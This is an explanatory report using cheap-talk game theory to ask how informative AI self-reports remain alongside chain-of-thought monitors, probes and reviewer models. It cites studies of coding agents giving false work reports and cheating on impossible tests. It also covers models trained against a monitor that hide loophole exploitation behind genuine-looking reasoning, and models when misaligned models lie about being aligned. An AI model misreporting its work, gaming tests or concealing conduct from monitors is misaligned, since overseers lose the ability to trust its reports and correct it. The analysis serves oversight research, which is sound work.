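# Whether AI self-reports stay informative once extra monitoring channels are added

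## AI self-reports, costless messages and the channels added to them

An AI self-report is a statement that an AI model makes about its own behaviour, knowledge or aims, such as that it followed its instructions or ran the tests. These statements matter most where nobody watches the work. A developer who gives a long job to a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) usually comes back to a summary and uses it to decide what to check. Overseers now read self-reports alongside other evidence, such as the text a model writes while reasoning, measurements of its internal activity, and reviews by other models. How informative self-reports remain alongside that evidence is partly a question about current models and partly one for game theory, where economists have studied costless statements by interested parties since the early 1980s.

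*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the logs of real programming sessions. A user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and hit the same errors, because the new code discarded every chunk of SQL that began with a comment, and every chunk did. When Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from other sessions against the agents' own records, they found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, about 37%. That figure includes honest errors and overconfidence as well as anything worse, so it doesn't measure lying, but it is a reason for an overseer to want a second source.

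Suppose the agent ends its report with "I followed your instructions", and its overseer can also check the agent's chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer), a score from a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and flags signs of deception), and a second model's review of the session. Each of these, like the report, is a channel, meaning a source from which the overseer learns about the agent. If all four agree, they may be separate pieces of evidence, or they may repeat the same one.

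### Costless messages

In game theory, the agent is a sender, who knows something and speaks, and the overseer is a receiver, who listens and acts. The agent's statement "I followed your instructions" is cheap talk because making it does not directly change anyone's payoff, it binds nobody, and the overseer cannot verify it from the words alone. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements can still matter because the receiver's response to them affects payoffs. A sender whose interests match the receiver's therefore loses by misleading the receiver.

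Their example is a firm with two jobs and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. The firm wants an able person in the demanding job and a less able one in the undemanding job. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm believes her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her claim to be able, since she would make it either way.

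Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the conditions. The sender's message must be the best one available given how the receiver responds to it. The receiver's action must be best given her beliefs, and those beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from what the sender tends to say in each situation.

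Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, however well the two sides' interests match. If a firm ignores everything a worker says, her messages may as well be unrelated to her ability, and the firm is then right to ignore them. An AI agent that pastes the same cheerful summary under every job and an overseer who has stopped reading the summaries are in a very similar situation. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Theorists have proposed credibility refinements, which are rules that discard equilibria in which a receiver ignores a claim that deserves belief.

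A sender who always wants the same thing can also convey some information. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The buyer learns nothing from "Both are excellent", but the seller can credibly say which good is better, and in the worked example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By analogy, an agent that cares only about approval might still be believable about which half of its work is weaker. Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, since a small preference for selling one good over the other could break them.

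### How much a biased sender reveals

Most oversight falls somewhere between shared interests and open conflict, and the standard model of that middle ground comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Put in terms of the coding agent, let the state ω be the share of the job that the agent got right, anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The agent knows ω. The overseer reads a message and chooses an action a, the share of the work to accept without checking. Payoffs fall with the square of the error:

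- overseer: −(a − ω)²
- agent: −(a − ω − b)²

The overseer does best at a = ω, when it accepts the work exactly as much as the work deserves. The agent does best when the overseer accepts b more than that. The gap b is the agent's bias, and both sides know its size. Saying that a model "wants" this extra acceptance is shorthand for saying that its choices tend towards it. Training could plausibly produce such a tendency. Yang and colleagues note that current reward signals may favour responses that look complete, while faithful reporting is harder to measure.

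Exact figures cannot survive in this game. Take b = 0.12 and a true state of 0.20. If the overseer believed precise claims, the agent would claim 0.32. If she learned to subtract 0.12, it would claim 0.44, and no discount ends the race. What can survive, as Farrell and Rabin explain, is vagueness. When the overseer responds to only a few coarse messages, the smallest exaggeration on offer may be too big to tempt the agent. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this shape, with the sender in effect reporting only the interval in which the state lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired them; the theorem stands.)

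A single condition fixes the lengths of the intervals. Let two neighbouring intervals run from p to q and from q to r. The overseer answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, which is her best guess. An agent whose state is exactly q must be indifferent between the two answers, or else agents just to one side of q would switch messages. So its ideal action, q + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

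q + b = ½ [ (p + q)/2 + (q + r)/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

r − q = (q − p) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so claims of poor work are more precise than claims of good work. This is to be expected, since an agent biased upwards has little reason to understate the quality of its work.

With b = 0.12, each interval must be 0.48 longer than the one before it. Two intervals of length x and x + 0.48 must add up to 1, so x = 0.26. The agent says "low" when the state is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above, and the overseer accepts 0.13 of the work after "low" and 0.63 after "high". At a state of 0.26 the agent's ideal is 0.38, which is 0.25 from either action, so it is indifferent between the two messages. An agent at 0.20 has an ideal of 0.32, which is 0.19 from the action after "low" and 0.31 from the action after "high", so it admits to poor work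 even if it doesn't value honesty. An agent at 0.95 also gets only 0.63, because neither message would get it more. Three intervals would need 3x + 1.44 = 1, which has no positive solution. When b is 0.25 or more, even two intervals do not fit, and only babbling remains.

The agent's incentive to misreport leaves the agent itself worse off. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which turns the game into a benchmark for language models, calculates that at b = 0.12 the agent loses an average of 0.0496 in the two-interval equilibrium. It would lose only 0.0144 if it always revealed the exact state and the overseer believed it. Both sides would gain if the agent could commit to the truth in advance, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so. Training a model to report honestly is partly an attempt to impose that commitment from outside.

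### Informativeness and added information

A report's informativeness is the average amount by which reading it reduces the overseer's uncertainty about the truth. This is called mutual information, written I(T; R) for a truth T and a report R, and is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the example above, the agent says "low" 26% of the time and "high" 74% of the time, which comes to about 0.83 bits. Hasani Balyani and colleagues sort the states into 20 bins and rescale mutual information so that babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1. Their values for the most informative equilibrium at each level of bias are shown below, with babbling added for comparison.

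| Bias b | Intervals | Overseer's average loss | Informativeness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0 |

Even a very small bias costs a lot of detail: at b = 0.01 nearly half the information has gone.

Informativeness differs from accuracy. If an agent follows its instructions in 95 jobs out of 100 and reports that it did so in all 100, it is right 95% of the time, but its reports don't help the overseer tell which jobs went wrong. If an agent always overstates its success by exactly 0.12, every figure it gives is false, but a reader who knows this can subtract 0.12 to get the true one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a paper on training models to write more revealing reasoning, uses a toy model to make a similar point about chains of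 thought. The toy model reduces the trace to whether it expresses a plan to cheat on a coding test, and the code to whether it does cheat. If half the runs pair an open plan with cheating and the other half pair honest reasoning with honest code, reading the trace gives one full bit of information about whether the code cheats. If every run is an openly described cheat, every trace is truthful, but the mutual information is zero because the code cheats every time.

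An overseer who has already looked at the trace, the probe score and the second model's review also needs to know how much the report adds to them. This added information is the average drop in her uncertainty when she reads the report last. In symbols, it is I(T; R | C), the same mutual information conditioned on the other channels C.

If an agent fails a job half the time and its report is always right, the report alone provides one bit of information about the outcome. If the agent's chain of thought also always shows what happened, the report adds nothing. If the chain of thought is right only nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the report removes all of it. A report that is uninformative alone can also become informative when read with another record. For example, if a log lists two commands in random order and the agent reports that "the first one failed",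 neither the log nor the report identifies the failed command alone, but together they do.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Ghosh collected 55 cheats, and when asked afterwards for a final report, the models named the trick every time. A judge model caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, whether it read only the reports or the full session record. Provided that the full record excluded the reports, they were redundant for the judge's verdict. However, fixed rules applied to the host machine's own records caught only 27 of the cheats, so an overseer whose only other channel was those rules would have learned of the other 28 from the reports. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the cheats were plain ones that nobody had tried to hide, so the result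 illustrates the concept better than it predicts what a concealing model would do.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show how the quantity limits a monitor. Write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and Y for the property the overseer cares about, such as whether the code games its tests. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal reader gains by seeing the trace as well as the prompt. Then

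0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 I(Y; Z | X) )

X need not be a prompt for the inequality to hold. If X is the other channels and Z is the self-report, the inequality limits how much the report can improve the overseer's accuracy. The property Y also matters, because a text can contain a lot of information about the code but none about the point at issue. For example, a report might list every edited file but omit where the agent found the answers.

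The cap applies to an ideal reader, and real readers fall short of it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two causes. A monitor may wrongly predict from the trace what the model will do, or it may predict this well enough but fail to classify it as misconduct. An overseer may therefore get no use from information that is present in a channel.

### Who controls each channel

Developers tend to present monitoring as layers. OpenAI, for example, lists chain-of-thought monitoring alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. But the number of layers matters less to the value of a self-report than who controls each one. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) observes that people usually communicate through several channels, only some of which let them misreport without cost. In his model, the sender can use both ordinary cheap talk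 and a second kind of message in which misreporting is costly. As that cost shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, so a second channel changes the game to the extent that misreporting through it is costly.

The model writes both its self-report and its chain of thought. If it could shape both freely, the two would amount to one longer message. According to Wolitzky's notes, a larger vocabulary makes no new outcome possible once the sender has a message for every response the receiver might make. The chain of thought may still be harder to fake than the report, because the model often needs that text to do the task. This is presumably why monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports.

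A probe differs from a self-report because the overseer computes its score from the model's activations, not directly from anything the model writes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) studies linear probes, the common kind. The model does not compose its activations as it composes a report, although training can change them. The signed log of tool calls that Ghosh kept outside the agent's reach is a similar source, because the agent chooses its actions but does not control how the log describes them.

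The remaining channel consists of reviews by other models, and their independence depends on what they read. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI has GPT-5.4 Thinking review the tool use and internal reasoning in its coding agents' sessions afterwards and pass suspicious cases to people. The reviewer's judgement is separate from the agent's, but half of its evidence is text that the agent wrote. A reviewer that saw only the agent's report and trace could assess the agent's account but would have no separate view of the work.

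### Four positions

Theorists and AI researchers have grounds for four different answers to what happens to a self-report when an overseer adds channels, and more than one can be true of the same system. The first is that an overseer who can catch some false claims discourages lying, so the remaining claims deserve more belief. The second is that monitoring can make the report less informative, because an overseer with her own evidence responds differently to what the model says, which may give the model less reason to be precise. The third is that agreement between channels proves little when a single sender writes or shapes several of them, because that sender can make them consistent. The fourth is that penalising a model for what a channel shows teaches it to hide the conduct from that channel rather than stop it. For example, when Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for satisfying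 a monitor, it produced genuine-looking reasoning before answers that exploited a loophole.

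## When a costless claim deserves belief

Babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game because ordinary equilibrium analysis gives words no meaning of their own. A message means whatever the receiver takes it to mean, which may be nothing. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the job applicant Sally could say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, and this would work as well as plain English if the firm knew the code.

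Game theorists have a method for discarding implausible equilibria when messages are costly. They pick a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium, ask which types of sender could gain by sending it, and restrict what the receiver may conclude from it. A sender's type is their private information, such as whether they have high ability. The best-known version of the method is Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion (1987).

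*Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) explains why this method has nothing to examine when messages are costless. In any equilibrium with unused messages, the sender could instead choose at random between a message already in use and all the unused ones. The receiver would then draw the same conclusion from each of them, and the sender would lose nothing because messages are costless. The outcome would be the same, but no message would be unused, so every equilibrium outcome passes, including babbling.

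The solution is to take the ordinary meaning of words into account. If both sides speak English, the receiver understands an unexpected sentence and only has to decide whether to believe it. Economists call this the rich-language assumption. In Farrell and Rabin's account, a sensible listener starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### Claims that only the truthful want believed

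In Farrell and Rabin's example, the firm Rayco initially puts the chance that Sally is able at 50%. Each cell below gives Sally's payoff, then Rayco's. The last two rows are alternative versions of the game.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High (both versions) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, version A: the demanding job would overwhelm her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, version B: the demanding job pays too well to refuse | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

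If Rayco ignores what Sally says, it gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, while the demanding job is worth 0.5. An able Sally then gets 0. If she says "My ability is high" and Rayco believes her, she gets 2 in version A, while a less able Sally who made the same claim would drop from 1 to 0. Farrell and Rabin call such a claim self-signalling, because the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. In version B, a less able Sally would rise from 1 to 2 by making the claim, so Rayco learns nothing from it. Saying "My ability is low" works no better in version B, because a less able Sally does not want Rayco to know that.

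A sender does not always reveal as much as her incentives allow. Farrell and Rabin show this with a second hiring problem, in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for either task, or as a well-paid manager who chooses between them. Hiring her as a manager is worth 3 to each side. Hiring her for the right task is worth 2 to Sally and 5 to Rayco, and hiring her for the wrong one is worth 1 to Sally and −2 to Rayco.

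In one equilibrium of this game, Sally names the right task and gets 2. But that equilibrium holds only if Rayco interprets "I won't tell you" as code for one of the tasks. If Rayco takes the refusal at face value, it still doesn't know which task is right, so its best reply is to make her manager, which gives it 3 rather than the 1.5 it would get by guessing. Sally therefore does better by refusing, whichever task is right, and Rayco learns less when it takes her words literally. Rayco could avoid this by committing to hire her for task 1 unless she asks for task 2, but it can't bind itself in a one-off conversation.

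### Four refinements

Farrell (1985), in *Credible neologisms in games of communication*, and then in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), turned this reasoning into a general test. A neologism is a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium but that has a plain meaning, "my type is in K", where K is some set of types. To believe it is to rule out every type outside K, keep the prior odds among those inside, and act accordingly. Relative to a given equilibrium, the neologism is credible if two conditions hold:

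- every type in K strictly prefers the action that follows belief to its equilibrium outcome;
- every type outside K likes its equilibrium outcome at least as well as that action.

An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no set K yields a credible neologism. Babbling is neologism-proof in version B of the Sally game but not in version A, where "My ability is high" is a credible neologism against it.

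Farrell's test checks only one simple sentence at a time, so it can miss a way for the sender to communicate. Suppose either a coding agent's tests or its documentation is faulty, with even odds, and only the agent knows which. The overseer's default is to redo the whole job, which is worth 2 to her and 0 to the agent. Repairing the faulty part is worth 3 to her and 2 to the agent, while repairing the wrong part is worth 0 to her and 1 to the agent. "The tests are faulty" is not a credible neologism, because an agent with faulty documentation would also prefer that she repair the tests rather than redo everything. The matching claim about the documentation fails for the same reason, so babbling is neologism-proof, even though both sides do best when she repairs the faulty part.

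Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1990), in *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, allow the sender a longer speech, called an announcement. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, describe its form. The sender names a set of types, states what each type in the set would say, and then says one of those things. The agent could announce, "One of the two parts is faulty, I would name whichever it is, and it is the tests." Such a speech is credible if the types in the set gain from it, no type outside the set would gain by imitating it, and no type inside would do better by saying what another type would say. The agent's announcement meets these conditions, so babbling is not announcement-proof here.

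Matthews and colleagues defined strong, ordinary and weak versions of announcement-proofness. Under the strong version, any announcement of this kind is enough to discard an equilibrium, while the other two require the announcement to meet further conditions. They presented the three versions as nested, but Conlon (1997) showed in *Coordination and weak announcement proofness* that the weak version is not always weaker than the ordinary one.

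Rabin's credible message rationalizability, from *Communication between rational agents* (1990), assumes only that both sides are rational and that both expect the receiver to believe credible messages. It does not require equilibrium, in which each side correctly predicts the other's strategy. A claim must meet two strict conditions to be credible. If the receiver believes it, every sender type it truthfully describes must get the best outcome that type could get from a rational receiver. Her response must also remain the best one after she allows for other types who might make the claim falsely. "My ability is high" meets both conditions in version A.

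Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, propose the narrowest test, which they call "no incentive to separate". It asks about a single type, the lowest, meaning the one that no other type wants to resemble. An equilibrium passes if the lowest type likes its outcome at least as well as what it would get if the receiver knew exactly what it was. In symbols, write a(0) for the action the lowest type receives in equilibrium and a*(0) for the receiver's best action against that type. The condition is

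U(a(0), 0) ≥ U(a*(0), 0)

where U is the sender's payoff.

### The tests applied to a biased agent

The coding agent with a bias of 0.12, from the Crawford-Sobel model described earlier, shows how much the results of these tests can differ. In its most informative equilibrium, the agent reports "low" when the share of the job it got right is below 0.26 and "high" otherwise. The overseer accepts 0.13 of the work after a "low" report and 0.63 after a "high" one. The calculations below are original to this report, not published results, and assume that an overseer who believes a claim accepts the midpoint of the claimed range.

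Consider the unexpected claim "my state is at least t". If the overseer believes it, she accepts (1 + t)/2. The claim is credible in Farrell's sense if an agent at exactly t is indifferent between this and the 0.63 it already gets, so that its ideal lies halfway between the two:

t + 0.12 = ½ [ 0.63 + (1 + t)/2 ]

This gives t = 0.593 and an action of 0.797. An agent at 0.593 has an ideal of 0.713, which is 0.083 from either action. Every agent above 0.593 prefers 0.797, and every agent below it prefers what it has. So "the state is at least 0.593" is a credible neologism, and the two-interval equilibrium fails Farrell's test. (A much smaller claim, that the state lies between 0.015 and 0.265, passes too. It would move the overseer's action from 0.13 to 0.14.)

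The claim "my state is at least 0.593" cannot stay true once the overseer starts to act on it. When agents above 0.593 stop saying "high", those who still say it lie between 0.26 and 0.593, and the overseer's best response to "high" falls from 0.63 to 0.427. Agents with states as low as 0.492 now prefer to claim at least 0.593, which is false for those between 0.492 and 0.593. If each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest behaviour, both boundaries move down. By the fourth round no agent sends the lowest message, and the one remaining boundary settles back towards 0.26, because no three-interval equilibrium exists at this bias.

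Critics find Farrell's test too strong because it can reject the best available equilibrium without identifying another to replace it. Lai and Lim note that no equilibrium of this version of the Crawford-Sobel model is neologism-proof. This is true even when babbling is the only equilibrium. At a bias of 0.3, by the same arithmetic, the claim that the state is at least 0.267 is credible against babbling. Farrell acknowledged in his abstract that in some games no equilibrium passes.

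The lowest-type condition is more useful because it rules out babbling and keeps the two-interval equilibrium. An agent at state 0, where all its work failed, would like the overseer to accept 0.12 of that work. If the overseer knew the state, she would accept nothing, which is 0.12 below the agent's ideal. In the two-interval equilibrium she accepts 0.13, only 0.01 above the ideal, so the agent prefers not to reveal its state. Under babbling she accepts half of the work, which is 0.38 above the ideal, so the agent would rather admit that everything failed.

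When states are evenly spread, the condition is that the lowest interval must be no longer than 4b, which is 0.48 at b = 0.12. The two-interval equilibrium meets this condition because its lowest interval has length 0.26, but babbling does not, because its only interval has length 1.

| Refinement | Babbling at b = 0.12 | Two intervals at b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Neologism-proofness | rejected | rejected |
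| Announcement-proofness | rejected | rejected |
| Credible message rationalizability | not ruled out | not ruled out |
| No incentive to separate | rejected | kept |

The verdicts in the middle two rows come from Chen and colleagues and apply to this version of the model (evenly spread states and squared losses) whenever it has more than one equilibrium. Rabin's standard has no effect because each state has a different ideal action, but a claim about a range of states leads to only one action, so it cannot give everyone it describes their best outcome.

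### Why admissions of failure have special force

An equilibrium can reasonably be judged by its worst type because a sender who exaggerates has little reason to claim to be worse than it is. Chen and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium always passes this test in Crawford and Sobel's model, and that under a regularity condition only the most informative one does. The test does not always pick out one outcome. If the state can only be 0, ½ or 1, with equal odds and a bias below ¼, babbling fails, but full revelation and an equilibrium in which only the lowest type reveals itself both pass.

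They also support the condition by adding evidence to the game. Suppose an agent can prove that its work is no better than it really is, for instance by displaying a failing test. This option adds no new equilibrium outcomes, but it eliminates every equilibrium that fails the condition, because the lowest type would do better by offering the proof. Proof in the other direction has a much larger effect. If an agent could prove that its work is no worse than it really is, the best agents would do so, then the next best, and so on until every agent had revealed the quality of its work. An overseer who can choose what evidence to make available should therefore care most about proof of success.

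A second argument adds a little honesty to the game. In one variant, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. In another, the sender faces a small penalty for lying that depends on the size of the lie. Chen and colleagues show that the equilibria that remain as these disturbances shrink to zero satisfy the condition, provided that higher types send higher messages (and, where lying is penalised, that higher messages lead to higher actions). Kartik had reached a related result for games with a penalty for lying: under his restriction on beliefs, any positive penalty rules out babbling if the game has an informative equilibrium. If training leaves a language model with even a slight tendency towards accurate statements, that is some reason to expect its reports to be informative when it has a stake in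 the outcome, though less informative than an honest model's.

In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) restrict both sides to strategies in which the sender uses higher messages for higher states and the receiver responds to higher messages with higher actions. Under a standard regularity condition, learning through repeated best responses then leads to a single informative equilibrium. The boundary's return to 0.26 in the example above is a small instance of this process.

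### Refusals and follow-up questions

Farrell's test does better in the laboratory than its record on the Crawford-Sobel model might suggest. Lai and Lim had human subjects play two games, each with two equally likely types of sender. In both games, the sender earned 20 by revealing its type and an average of 30 if the receiver stayed ignorant. In one game, each type earned 30 if the receiver stayed ignorant, so both gained by refusing to reveal, and the refusal was a credible neologism against full revelation. In the other, one type earned 50 from the receiver's ignorance and the other earned 10, so only the first had a reason to refuse.

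In Lai and Lim's experiment, subjects played the fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and receivers appeared to understand why senders deviated. Lai and Lim chose games where the neologism-proofness test singles out an equilibrium, so their results do not help with games where it rejects every equilibrium. They also note that other experiments have robustly found that people communicate more than equilibrium predicts, perhaps because they dislike lying.

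All four refinements assume a single message followed by an action, but an overseer can usually ask a model another question. Baliga and Sjöström show that a follow-up question can backfire. One of their games has three equally likely types, a, b and c. With only one message, types a and b both say "I am a or b" and get 2 each, while c identifies itself and gets 1. If the receiver can then ask which of the two it is, a and b would answer truthfully, since each gets 4 when the receiver knows its identity. But c, foreseeing the question, would pose as one of them and get 3. The partial disclosure breaks down, and the receiver's average payoff falls from about 3.67 to 3, so she would do better if she could promise not to ask. In another of their games, the prospect of further questions helps, because it defeats the objection to full revelation.

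### "I am aligned"

A model's claim to be aligned, which an overseer would most like to believe, is less credible than any of these. Suppose a model is either aligned, meaning that its aims match the overseer's, or misaligned. The model knows which it is, but the overseer does not. She can trust it with unsupervised work or restrict it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and follow the pattern of version B of the Sally game. The model's payoff is listed first.

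| Model | Trust | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Misaligned | 1, −9 | 0, 0 |

If she thinks the model is aligned with probability p, trusting it has an expected payoff of p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, so she trusts it only when p is above 0.9. In this example p is 0.8, so without further information she restricts it.

If the listener believes a model that says "I am aligned", the model's payoff rises from 0 to 1 whether it is aligned or misaligned. The aligned model's gain satisfies the first of Farrell's conditions, but the misaligned model's gain violates the second. A longer announcement that gives each type its own line does not help, because a misaligned model would do better using the aligned model's line. The claim also fails Rabin's standard, because trust is no longer the listener's best response once she allows for misaligned models making the same claim. Babbling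 itself satisfies "no incentive to separate", since a misaligned model that identified itself would get the restriction it already has. "I am misaligned" would deserve belief, but no model in this game gains by saying it.

No equilibrium can make the claim useful either. If one message led to trust more often than another, both types would send it, and it would no longer distinguish them. So every message in use must lead to trust equally often. If the overseer's prior is above 0.9, she trusts the model because of what she already believed, so the statement still adds nothing.

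Like the seller with two goods, a sender that always wants the same thing can sometimes do better. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that it gains credibility by degrading the information that serves it. An example in Wolitzky's lecture notes is easy to adapt to work assignments. A model is equally likely to suit a small job or a large one. Whichever it suits, it values the large job at 2, the small one at 1 and no job at 0. The overseer assigns a job only if she is at least 75% sure that it is the right one, so without information she assigns none.

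Suppose a model suited to the large job always says "large", and a model suited to the small job says "large" a third of the time and "small" otherwise. "Small" is then always true, and the model that says it gets the small job, worth 1. "Large" is true 75% of the time, which leaves the overseer indifferent, so she can respond to it by assigning the large job half the time. That is also worth 1 to the model on average, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Both sides do better than they would if the model sent no message.

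This works because the sender does worst when the receiver is unsure. An AI model, by contrast, always does better when the overseer is more confident that it is aligned, because she gives it more freedom. Aligned and misaligned models therefore both want her confidence to be as high as possible. Adding intermediate levels of supervision would not change that.

A misaligned model can gain by lying about its aims, so better wording cannot make its account of them informative, although a monitor that penalized false claims could. The same model may still have reason to report other things truthfully. Suppose it wants a job to succeed, perhaps to earn trust, and reports that a software package will not install. Misleading the overseer about the package would make the job less likely to succeed, so she has reason to believe the report even though she learns nothing from what the model says about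 its aims.

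## The case that added channels discourage lying

An overseer learns nothing from "I am aligned" when an aligned and a misaligned model would gain equally from being believed. A monitor that flags false claims more often than true ones can change this, because the two models then face different odds of being flagged for the same claim, and one of them may find the risk not worth taking. Seidmann (1990) gave an early version of this idea. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) describes Seidmann's senders as agreeing on which of the receiver's choices they prefer but differing over lotteries between those choices, which lets a receiver with information of her own tell them apart.

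### Two gambles behind one claim

Take the aligned and misaligned models from the last game and add a monitor that flags a share d of false claims and a share f of true ones. Suppose for now that the overseer follows a fixed rule:

- she trusts a model whose claim to be aligned goes unflagged, which is worth 1 to the model;
- she penalises a model whose claim the monitor flags, which is worth −c;
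- she gives a model that admits to being misaligned some restricted work, which is worth a.

For a misaligned model, claiming to be aligned is worth

(1 − d) − dc = 1 − d(1 + c)

It does at least as well by admitting the truth when this is no more than a, which means

d ≥ (1 − a) / (1 + c)

With a = 0.2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.4, so a monitor can stop the lying even if it would miss more than half of the lies. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of true claims (f = 0.05), an aligned model still makes the claim, because the claim is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 to it and a false admission is worth only 0.2. It would stop making the claim only if f also passed 0.4. The rule therefore separates aligned from misaligned models whenever f is below the threshold and d is above it.

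The monitor abruptly makes the self-report informative at the threshold. Just below it, every misaligned model claims to be aligned, so the report adds nothing to the flags. Just above it, every misaligned model admits it is misaligned, so the overseer can identify the misaligned models from the report alone. If 80% of models are aligned, the report then provides 0.72 bits of information.

| Admission is worth (a) | Flagged claim costs (c) | Detection rate needed |
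|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Detection encourages honest reports only if a caught lie leaves the model worse off than an admission would. In the first row both are worth 0, so a misaligned model loses nothing by lying. The last row describes a developer who withdraws any model it finds to be misaligned, however it finds out. This policy removes the model's reason to admit anything. Training that rewards a model for admitting faults has the opposite effect because it raises a.

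A heavy penalty can make up for a weak monitor. With a penalty of c = 7, a monitor that catches only 15% of lies is good enough, but false alarms then reduce the value of the claim to an aligned model from 0.90 to 0.60. Above c = 15, aligned models would stop making the claim. It is also unclear how large c can be for an AI system. An overseer can retrain or withdraw a model, but this deters lying only if the prospect affects the model's choices.

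### What a flag means when nobody lies

An overseer who is free to choose would not keep to this rule. If the rule works, no misaligned model claims to be aligned, so every flagged claim is a false alarm from an aligned model. The overseer gets 1 from trusting that model and, assuming a penalty gives her the same payoff as a restriction, 0 from penalising it, so she ignores the flag. A misaligned model that foresees this will lie, because lying is then certain to win her trust. But if every misaligned model lied, she would have good reason to act on flags again.

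The equilibrium is a mixture. Suppose that d = 0.8, f = 0.05 and 80% of models are aligned. As before, the overseer trusts a model only when she is at least 90% sure of it. Misaligned models lie with a probability q that leaves her exactly 90% sure after a flagged claim. She acts on a share s of flags that leaves a misaligned model indifferent between lying and admitting. Among all models, 4% are aligned ones with a flagged claim, and 16% would be misaligned ones with a flagged claim if all of them lied. So

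0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16q) = 0.9, which gives q = 1/36

1 − 0.8s(1 + 1) = 0.2, which gives s = 1/2

Only one misaligned model in 36 lies, and the report still conveys 0.67 of the possible 0.72 bits. The overseer's average payoff is 0.75. Without the monitor, she would restrict every model and get 0. If she had the monitor but every model still claimed to be aligned, the report would be useless and she would get 0.40. If she could commit to acting on slightly more than half of the flags, she would get about 0.78, so being unable to commit lowers her payoff only slightly in this example.

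It matters much more when she already has a high opinion of the model.

| Share of models that are aligned | Share of misaligned models that lie |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 69% |
| 99.5% | all |

If the overseer is more than 99.3% confident that the model is aligned, she would ignore a flag even if every misaligned model lied, because most flags would still be false alarms. The monitor would then not deter lying. This is a problem for the argument, since developers would normally deploy a model only if they thought it very likely to be aligned. A lower false positive rate helps, because the share of misaligned models that lie is proportional to that rate. Taking the decision away from the overseer also helps, for instance by having software suspend every flagged session. She must also keep her promise to treat an admission better than a caught lie, even though she learns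 from either one that the model is misaligned.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, solve a game with a similar detector but a more hostile sender, who always wants the receiver to guess wrong. They find no equilibrium in which the message fully reveals the truth. When one answer is likely enough in advance, the receiver ignores the alarms, as in the table above. Their worked example uses a detector with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. By their formulas, the alarms then affect the receiver's choice only when the prior probability is between about 0.19 and 0.67.

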